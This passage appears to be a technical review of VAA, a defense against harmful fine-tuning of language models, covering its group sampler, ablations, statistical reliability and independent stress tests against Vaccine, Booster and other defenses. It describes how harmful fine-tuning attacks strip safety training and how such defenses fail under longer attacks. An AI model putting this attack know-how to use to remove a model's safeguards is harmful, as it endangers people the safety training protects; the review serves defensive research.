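In the example that is 0.15 per step. After 20 steps the log-odds would average 3, a probability of about 95%. Chen and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples for five epochs with a batch size of 8, or about 1,250 steps. Over that run, even a lasting gap of 0.03 between the objectives would take the vulnerable group to nearly 98% at this step size. A much smaller $\eta_q$ would leave the groups close to equal throughout, so the unstated step size has a large effect on what the method does.

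Very small probabilities also cause jumps. If the invulnerable group's probability has fallen to 5% and the group is sampled with an objective of 0.5, its reward is 10, and its probability rises to about 12.5% in one step. The original EXP3 mixes in some uniform sampling to keep every probability above a minimum, but the algorithm Chen and colleagues print leaves this out.

Sagawa and colleagues' version of group DRO multiplies each example's gradient by the weight of its group. VAA instead uses the weight as the probability of sampling from that group, which on average moves the model in the same direction.

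The derivation of the probability update contains a sign error. Chen and colleagues start by choosing the new $q$ to maximize

$$\eta_q\sum_g q_g f_g - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\Vert\,q^{\text{old}}\big)$$

where the KL term keeps the new probabilities near the old ones. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to one, gives $q_g \propto q_g^{\text{old}}\exp(\eta_q f_g)$, as the paper's final formula has it. In between, they turn the maximization into a minimization but leave the first term positive. Taken literally, that line leads to $\exp(-\eta_q f_g)$ and favors the *easier* group. The final formula and the algorithm have the right sign, so this looks like a slip in the write-up and should not affect the experiments.

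### Where the sampler settles

The optimal solution does not always give every group an equal objective, and even in the ideal case the sampler does not always end up uniform, contrary to what Chen and colleagues write.

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, and the objectives are $f_V = 1 + w^2$ for the vulnerable group and $f_I = 0.2 + (w-0.5)^2$ for the invulnerable group. The vulnerable group's objective can't fall below 1, so the best value for the worst group is $w = 0$, where the invulnerable group's objective is only 0.45. The gap of 0.55 remains at this optimum, so the sampler keeps drifting towards drawing only vulnerable examples.

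Now let $f_V = 2 - w$ and $f_I = 0.5 + 2w$, with $w$ between 0 and 1. The best worst-case value is at $w = 0.5$, where both objectives equal 1.5. For the model to stay there, the average gradient must be zero:

$$-q_V + 2q_I = 0$$

This requires $q_V = 2/3$ and $q_I = 1/3$. Under uniform sampling, the average gradient would be positive, so training would lower $w$ and make the vulnerable group worse. Uniform sampling is therefore no evidence that the groups are balanced, since a perfectly balanced model can need unequal sampling probabilities. Plots of each group's loss and probability during training would have helped here, but Chen and colleagues show neither.

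Sagawa and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, but only for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one. A language model's loss isn't convex, and VAA also keeps changing $\lambda$, which changes the objective during training. The proof therefore doesn't cover VAA, and the case for its sampler has to come from experiments.

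### Removing parts of the method

Chen and colleagues tested several altered versions of VAA on SST-2, the movie-review task:

| Version | Harmful score | Fine-tuning accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full VAA | 20.00 | 91.00 |
| 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.08 | 91.20 |
| No groups | 26.42 | 90.08 |
| Importance sampling | 28.64 | 90.35 |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.26 | 90.15 |
| Invulnerable group only | 33.98 | 91.20 |

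Plain supervised fine-tuning scored 32.87 on the same task. Training without groups improved on that by about 6.5 points, and adding the groups and the adaptive sampler gained another 6.4. If the version without groups kept the weight perturbation, perturbation and grouping each account for about half of VAA's benefit. Chen and colleagues don't say whether it did, but without the perturbation it would differ little from plain fine-tuning.

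Training on the vulnerable group alone worked better than training on the invulnerable group alone, even though the vulnerable group is much smaller. So the trial run seems to pick out examples that are more useful for safety training. Both did much worse than full VAA, which suggests that the model needs both groups.

Surprisingly, importance sampling, which fixes the sampling probabilities in advance to compensate for unequal group sizes, did worse than ignoring the groups. Sagawa and colleagues found something similar on a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another. Fixed rebalancing reached 64.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. They think it overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. They also show that when losses are not convex, there may be no fixed weights that lead to the group DRO solution.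 But on their two image tasks, fixed rebalancing did nearly as well as group DRO.

Some details are missing, so VAA's results could have other explanations. Chen and colleagues set the sampling probability to the inverse of each group's frequency, which is ambiguous. If they weighted individual examples this way, training would draw from the two groups equally often. If they weighted whole groups, a vulnerable group with 15% of the data would be sampled 85% of the time, and the result should resemble training on vulnerable examples alone. The two scores are indeed close, at 28.64 and 29.26.

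It's also unclear whether the three versions with fixed sampling kept the weight perturbation. If they didn't, they differ from the version without groups in both sampling and perturbation, and importance sampling may have done worse because it had no perturbation. That would also explain why training on the invulnerable group alone was no better than plain fine-tuning.

Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In a single test on 1,000 prompts, a harmful score near 27 has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference between two such scores is uncertain by about 2 points. The 2.2-point worse result for importance sampling and the 1.1-point worse result from swapping examples are within the range of noise, but the 6.4-point gain from grouping is well outside it. Scores like 26.42 can't come from one test on 1,000 prompts, which would give only one decimal place.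 They may be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs or any error bars.

### Comparison with Vaccine and Booster

| Method | What it perturbs | Direction | Harmful data needed | Training cost (SFT = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Vaccine | Hidden embeddings | Raises the loss on safe answers | No | 2 |
| Booster | Weights | Lowers the loss on harmful answers | Yes | 3 |
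| VAA | Weights | Raises the loss on the sampled group's safe answers | Only for the trial run | 1.5 |

The compute figures are Chen and colleagues' counts of backward passes. For Vaccine and Booster, these counts roughly match the times Huang and colleagues measured in the Booster experiments, where alignment took 0.54 hours with plain fine-tuning, 1.06 with Vaccine and 1.86 with Booster. Chen and colleagues give no comparable timings for VAA. They report only that full training of a 7-billion-parameter model takes under an hour.

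VAA's figure of 1.5 backward passes per step depends on skipping the perturbation in many steps. A perturbed step takes two passes and an ordinary step takes one, so the average is 1.5 if the share of perturbed steps rises evenly from 0% to 100%. However, Chen and colleagues describe the objective as a blend of the two losses within each step, weighted by $\lambda$, which would take two passes from almost the beginning. They presumably perturbed with probability $\lambda$ instead, which gives the same gradient on average. By the end of training, each step takes as much computation as one of Vaccine's.

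The figure also leaves out the first stage, in which the provider needs an aligned model, a trial fine-tuning run, and repeated tests on all the alignment prompts. If the provider has to align that first model specially, the two rounds of alignment training take 2.5 times the computation of plain fine-tuning, not counting the trial run. A provider that reuses existing groups, as Chen and colleagues did for Qwen, avoids most of this extra work. The grouped sampling itself adds little training time, since Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO added less than 5%.

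Chen and colleagues suggest combining VAA with other alignment-stage defenses. Some evidence suggests that the effects of different perturbations can add up. With 500 alignment examples, Huang and colleagues lowered Booster's average harmful score from 45.08 to 41.20 by adding Vaccine, which required another pass per step. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* found that a similar combination produced the least harmful content, but Booster's mechanism alone preserved more explicit refusals. That test used only ten prompts and one run per setting, so it is weak evidence of a trade-off.

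Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OASIS*, raise a more basic objection to this family of defenses. They argue that the perturbations often conflict with the gradients on harmful data and so make harmful features easier to learn. Their method removes the conflicting part by projecting the perturbation so that it is orthogonal to the harmful gradient, and it concentrates training on the layers that matter most for safety. If $g_h$ is the harmful gradient, the standard projection is

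$$\epsilon_\perp = \epsilon - \frac{\epsilon^\top g_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert^2}\,g_h$$

Tang and colleagues report harmful scores about 60% below those of competitive baselines, across four language models and three tasks.

The objection could apply to VAA, because a change that makes safe answers less likely may well make harmful ones more likely. But this overlap may also be useful, because VAA moves the weights only temporarily, to train the model to withstand a harmful shift, and removing the harmful component could make that training less realistic. The *OASIS* abstract neither mentions VAA nor lists the baselines, so its 60% figure can't be treated as a comparison with VAA. A direct test would be to measure the angle between VAA's perturbation and the harmful gradient for each group, then run VAA with and without the projection.

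## How well VAA holds up in tests

Chen and colleagues compared VAA with plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and three earlier defenses (Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster). They aligned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 safe examples, then fine-tuned it for five epochs on 1,000 examples of a user's task (700 for AlpacaEval), 10% of them harmful. Both stages updated all of the model's parameters. The alignment data, the harmful examples and the test prompts all come from BeaverTails, so the experiments provide little evidence about other kinds of harmful data.

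### Scores on four tasks

The first five columns give harmful scores, and the last gives mean fine-tuning accuracy.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Mean | Mean accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 32.87 | 33.07 | 41.63 | 30.48 | 34.51 | 56.23 |
| RepNoise | 27.89 | 27.29 | 41.83 | 34.66 | 32.92 | 54.30 |
| Vaccine | 27.69 | 30.28 | 34.66 | 32.47 | 31.28 | 54.96 |
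| Booster | 25.90 | 31.87 | 41.04 | 40.24 | 34.76 | 56.15 |
| VAA | 20.00 | 21.12 | 31.08 | 27.09 | 24.82 | 56.77 |

VAA had the lowest harmful score on every task and lost no accuracy on average, but the model still answered about a quarter of the malicious prompts harmfully.

VAA improved on SFT by 12.9 points on SST-2 but by only 3.4 on AlpacaEval. Yet VAA's trial fine-tuning run uses Alpaca, another instruction-following dataset. If the trial run works by predicting which examples the user's task will endanger, AlpacaEval should be one of VAA's easier tasks. Perhaps training a model to follow instructions weakens refusals in a way that VAA and similar defenses handle badly. Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster all did worse than SFT on AlpacaEval. Even Antibody, which also intervenes during fine-tuning, had a harmful score of 24.18 there when Nguyen and colleagues tested it, compared with less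 than 2 on the other three tasks.

The accuracy figures give limited evidence of how VAA affects a model's abilities. On GSM8K, the model solved only 6% to 9% of the math problems with every method, so the experiment can't show whether VAA interferes with learning a hard task. Chen and colleagues also measured accuracy only on the task the model had just been trained on. They report no tests of general knowledge or reasoning, which a defense could damage without lowering accuracy on a task like classifying movie reviews.

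### More harmful data and more epochs

Chen and colleagues then varied the harmful ratio, with SST-2 as the user's task:

| Method | 0% harmful | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | Rise from 0% to 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 23.11 | 32.87 | 38.84 | 15.73 |
| RepNoise | 22.91 | 27.89 | 35.26 | 12.35 |
| Vaccine | 21.31 | 27.69 | 36.65 | 15.34 |
| Booster | 14.54 | 25.90 | 30.28 | 15.74 |
| VAA | 12.35 | 20.00 | 25.30 | 12.95 |

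VAA was again the safest at every ratio of harmful data, but most of its advantage over SFT doesn't depend on harmful data. It was already 10.8 points ahead when the user's data were entirely benign, and its lead grew only to 13.5 points when 20% of the data were harmful.

Chen and colleagues take the result at 0% as evidence that VAA also protects against benign fine-tuning, but the VAA model may have been safer to begin with. They don't report harmful scores from before the user's fine-tuning, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. The SFT score of 23.11 is also surprisingly high, since an SFT model fine-tuned on clean SST-2 data scored only 1.30 in Huang and colleagues' Booster experiments. Either Chen and colleagues' initial safety training was much weaker, or their full-parameter fine-tuning did much more damage.

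The results by epoch look similar. With 10% harmful data, VAA scored 14.60 after one epoch, 19.20 after three and 20.00 after five, while SFT went from 27.69 to 31.67 to 32.87. Both rose by a little over five points, so VAA stayed safer than SFT, but its safety declined about as much. Booster's score fell from 29.08 to 24.10 between the first epoch and the third. More harmful training shouldn't make a model safer, so a five-point swing is probably mostly noise.

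### How much of the lead could be chance

Chen and colleagues say they tested each model on 1,000 malicious prompts, but they seem to have used about 500. Nearly all the scores in their main comparisons match a whole number of harmful answers out of 502. For example, 165 out of 502 is 32.87%, and 130 is 25.90%. VAA's score of 20.00% on SST-2 matches 100 out of 500. Using so few prompts would make the scores noisier than the stated number implies.

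If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the shares of harmful answers from two models, tested on $n_1$ and $n_2$ prompts, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{h_1(1-h_1)}{n_1} + \frac{h_2(1-h_2)}{n_2}}$$

The standard error of the difference between VAA and Booster on SST-2 is about 2.7 points, so VAA's 5.9-point lead is a little over two standard errors. VAA's 3.4-point improvement over SFT on AlpacaEval has a standard error of 2.9 points and could easily be chance, as could its 3.6-point lead over Vaccine on GSM8K. Its 12.9-point improvement over SFT on SST-2 is more than four standard errors, and the choice of prompts alone can't easily explain why VAA ranks first on all four tasks.

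The formula treats the two tests as independent, so the real error is probably somewhat smaller if both models answered the same prompts. But the formula leaves out differences between training runs, which can be large, and Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs for these comparisons. For example, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives Booster's attack success rate on one benchmark as 68.2%, plus or minus 8.7 points.

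The accuracy figures for SST-2, AG News and GSM8K are all multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that these tests also used 500 questions each. If so, the model trained with VAA answered 43 GSM8K questions correctly (8.6%) and the SFT model answered 34 (6.8%), a difference of about one standard error.

### Why Booster did so much better in its own paper

Booster's mean harmful score in these experiments was 34.76, slightly worse than with no defense. Huang and colleagues reported a mean of 14.63 for Booster on the same four tasks with the same harmful ratio. On SST-2, Booster scored 8.30 in Huang and colleagues' paper and 25.90 in Chen and colleagues' paper, although the SFT scores were almost equal, at 33.70 and 32.87.

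The setups differ in several ways. Huang and colleagues used LoRA, 5,000 alignment examples and 20 epochs of alignment training, whereas Chen and colleagues used full-parameter training, 2,000 examples and five epochs. For the user's fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues ran 20 epochs, while Chen and colleagues ran five at three times the learning rate. The amount of alignment data alone might explain much of the gap, since Booster's score on the standard test rose to 26.60 when Huang and colleagues used only 500 alignment examples.

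Full-parameter training probably matters as well. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* compares defenses against full-parameter attacks, mainly on a small Qwen2.5 model, using three attack datasets and three benchmarks. Booster beat SFT in only three of the nine combinations, by at most 3.2 points. Vaccine did worse than SFT in eight and tied in the ninth. These results make Booster's poor performance relative to VAA believable.

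Chen and colleagues may still have run Booster with unsuitable settings, since they don't say how they chose them. Li and colleagues warn that both Vaccine and Booster can fail if their settings are wrong. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, Booster scored 5.20 with a penalty weight of 20 and 77.20 with a weight of 100. Settings that work with LoRA may not suit full-parameter training.

Here are the mean harmful scores from three papers that used the same four tasks:

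| Study | Training | Harmful ratio | SFT | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Huang and colleagues | LoRA | 10% | 29.98 | 25.15 | 14.63 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | LoRA | 20% | 33.57 | 40.86 | 19.04 |
| Chen and colleagues | Full-parameter | 10% | 34.51 | 31.28 | 34.76 |

Booster sometimes cuts the harmful score to less than half of SFT's and sometimes doesn't improve on it, while Vaccine can do better or worse than SFT. Chen and colleagues suggest that Booster and RepNoise struggle when harmful examples are mixed with a complex task such as GSM8K or AlpacaEval. The LoRA studies support this for AlpacaEval, where Booster barely improved on SFT, but not for GSM8K, where Booster cut the harmful score by more than half in both studies.

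Harmful scores from different papers aren't comparable even when the model and the harmful ratio match. With Qwen2.5-7B and 10% harmful data, *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports 68.70 for SFT, 61.40 for Vaccine and 59.80 for Booster. Chen and colleagues' final scores for the same model were about half as high. VAA's 24.82 can therefore be compared only with the other scores in its own paper.

### An independent test with much longer training

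Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), who had no part in VAA, have since put it through a harder test in *A Few Steps Further*, which examines what happens when someone downloads a defended model and keeps training it. They surveyed 15 defenses and argue that each assumes a limited attacker. VAA, for instance, trains a model to tolerate weight changes up to a certain size, so its safe answers are not guaranteed to survive fine-tuning that changes the weights more than that.

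Researchers applied six defenses, including VAA, Vaccine and Booster, to four chat models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. They then fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, using 9,000 harmful examples and no benign data for three epochs. This made 72 defended runs, plus 12 runs on the undefended models for comparison. They tested the model at 21 points during each run.

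The evaluation measures harmfulness by the average StrongREJECT score, in which a grading model rates each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be for the harmful request. It measures general capability by accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions from four standard benchmarks. Both matter because an attacker gains little from a model that no longer refuses but can't give a competent answer.

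Harmfulness rose from start to finish in all 72 defended runs, by an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, VAA and the other five defenses made practically no difference to harmfulness by the end of training. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

VAA on Zephyr was the study's clearest exception, with harmfulness never above 0.069 at any learning rate. But VAA had already cut the model's capability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack, and the score ended at 0.378 at the highest learning rate. StrongREJECT gives low marks to incompetent answers as well as refusals, so some of VAA's apparent resistance may come from the damage to the model.

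That damage probably comes from more than excessive refusal, because the capability test compares only the probabilities of the answer letters, and a model could score well on it while refusing every question in conversation. A more likely cause is that the objective Chen and colleagues wrote down covers only safe answers to potentially malicious prompts, with no term to preserve performance on ordinary ones.

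Results on Qwen3 were mixed. At the highest learning rate, the VAA model's harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while its capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. Most of the capability questions have four options, so the final model did about as well as guessing. It would be of little use to an attacker or to a customer who had fine-tuned it in good faith, although this experiment doesn't show whether ordinary fine-tuning causes the same loss of capability.

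### How far the independent test applies

This attack was far harsher than the one VAA was designed for. In Chen and colleagues' standard test, the model trains on 100 harmful examples five times each, or 500 counting repeats. In Zloczower and colleagues' test, it trains on 27,000, 54 times as many, with no legitimate task in between. Their attack was milder in one respect, because it used LoRA while Chen and colleagues updated every weight.

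So the results don't contradict Chen and colleagues' scores. Zloczower and colleagues did test their models after about 560 harmful examples, close to the exposure in the original experiments. But the learning rate was still rising to its full value at that point, so, as they caution, these early measurements are a poor substitute for testing a short attack.

The study has other limitations as a test of VAA in particular. Each run used a single random seed. The researchers had to adapt the released code to new models and data. They also started from chat models that already had safety training. They chose VAA's settings based on both harmfulness and capability, using the same questions they later used to report capability. A different implementation might have harmed Zephyr less or protected Llama-3.1 for longer.

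Still, they ran the same attack on the undefended models, so the Llama-3.1 result is hard to dismiss. It also fits earlier signs that these defenses weaken with more fine-tuning. In the Booster experiments, increasing the user's data from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, with 10% harmful in both cases, raised Booster's harmful score from 8.30 to 50.90. Nguyen and colleagues saw Booster's score climb steeply when they increased training from 10 epochs to 100.

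### Other stress tests

Several other 2026 papers leave VAA out of their comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues cite it but don't test against it, and *Safety Anchor* doesn't include it in its Qwen2.5 results. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the KDD conference, also omits VAA, but it does test Booster and Targeted Vaccine, so its results are a useful guide to how this type of defense performs.

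Hossain and colleagues searched over 40 configurations of each attack and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do than using a single fixed recipe. With Booster, the average harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B across the malicious attacks was within 0.04 of that of the undefended models. Targeted Vaccine lowered the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, and the attacks still made the models harmful.

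Booster did better against a weak attack of at most 64 training steps with 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned its settings for that attack, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, though only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness still reached 0.82 or higher with the tuned defenses. VAA could well show the same pattern, protecting against small amounts of harmful data but doing little to stop someone determined to remove the model's safety.

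RepNoise has proved fragile even without a stronger attacker. Zloczower and colleagues cite ICLR 2025 work by Qi, Wei and others in which changes as small as a new random seed or a different training program overturned RepNoise's original results.

One possible remedy is to simulate a longer attack during the alignment stage. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* proposes PATCHER, which blends the ordinary and perturbed losses as VAA does. VAA perturbs the weights with a single gradient step, whereas PATCHER uses the total change from many steps of simulated harmful fine-tuning. Running a new simulation for every update would take too much compute, so PATCHER reuses each simulated change for several updates.

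When the attacker trained on BeaverTails data, PATCHER reduced the attack success rate on one benchmark from 56.0% with SFT to 18.2%. When the attacker used Toxic-DPO instead, the rate on that benchmark fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%, so a longer simulation doesn't solve the problem in general. PATCHER doesn't use groups as VAA does, but the two ideas should be easy to combine because VAA's sampler would work the same way with a longer perturbation.
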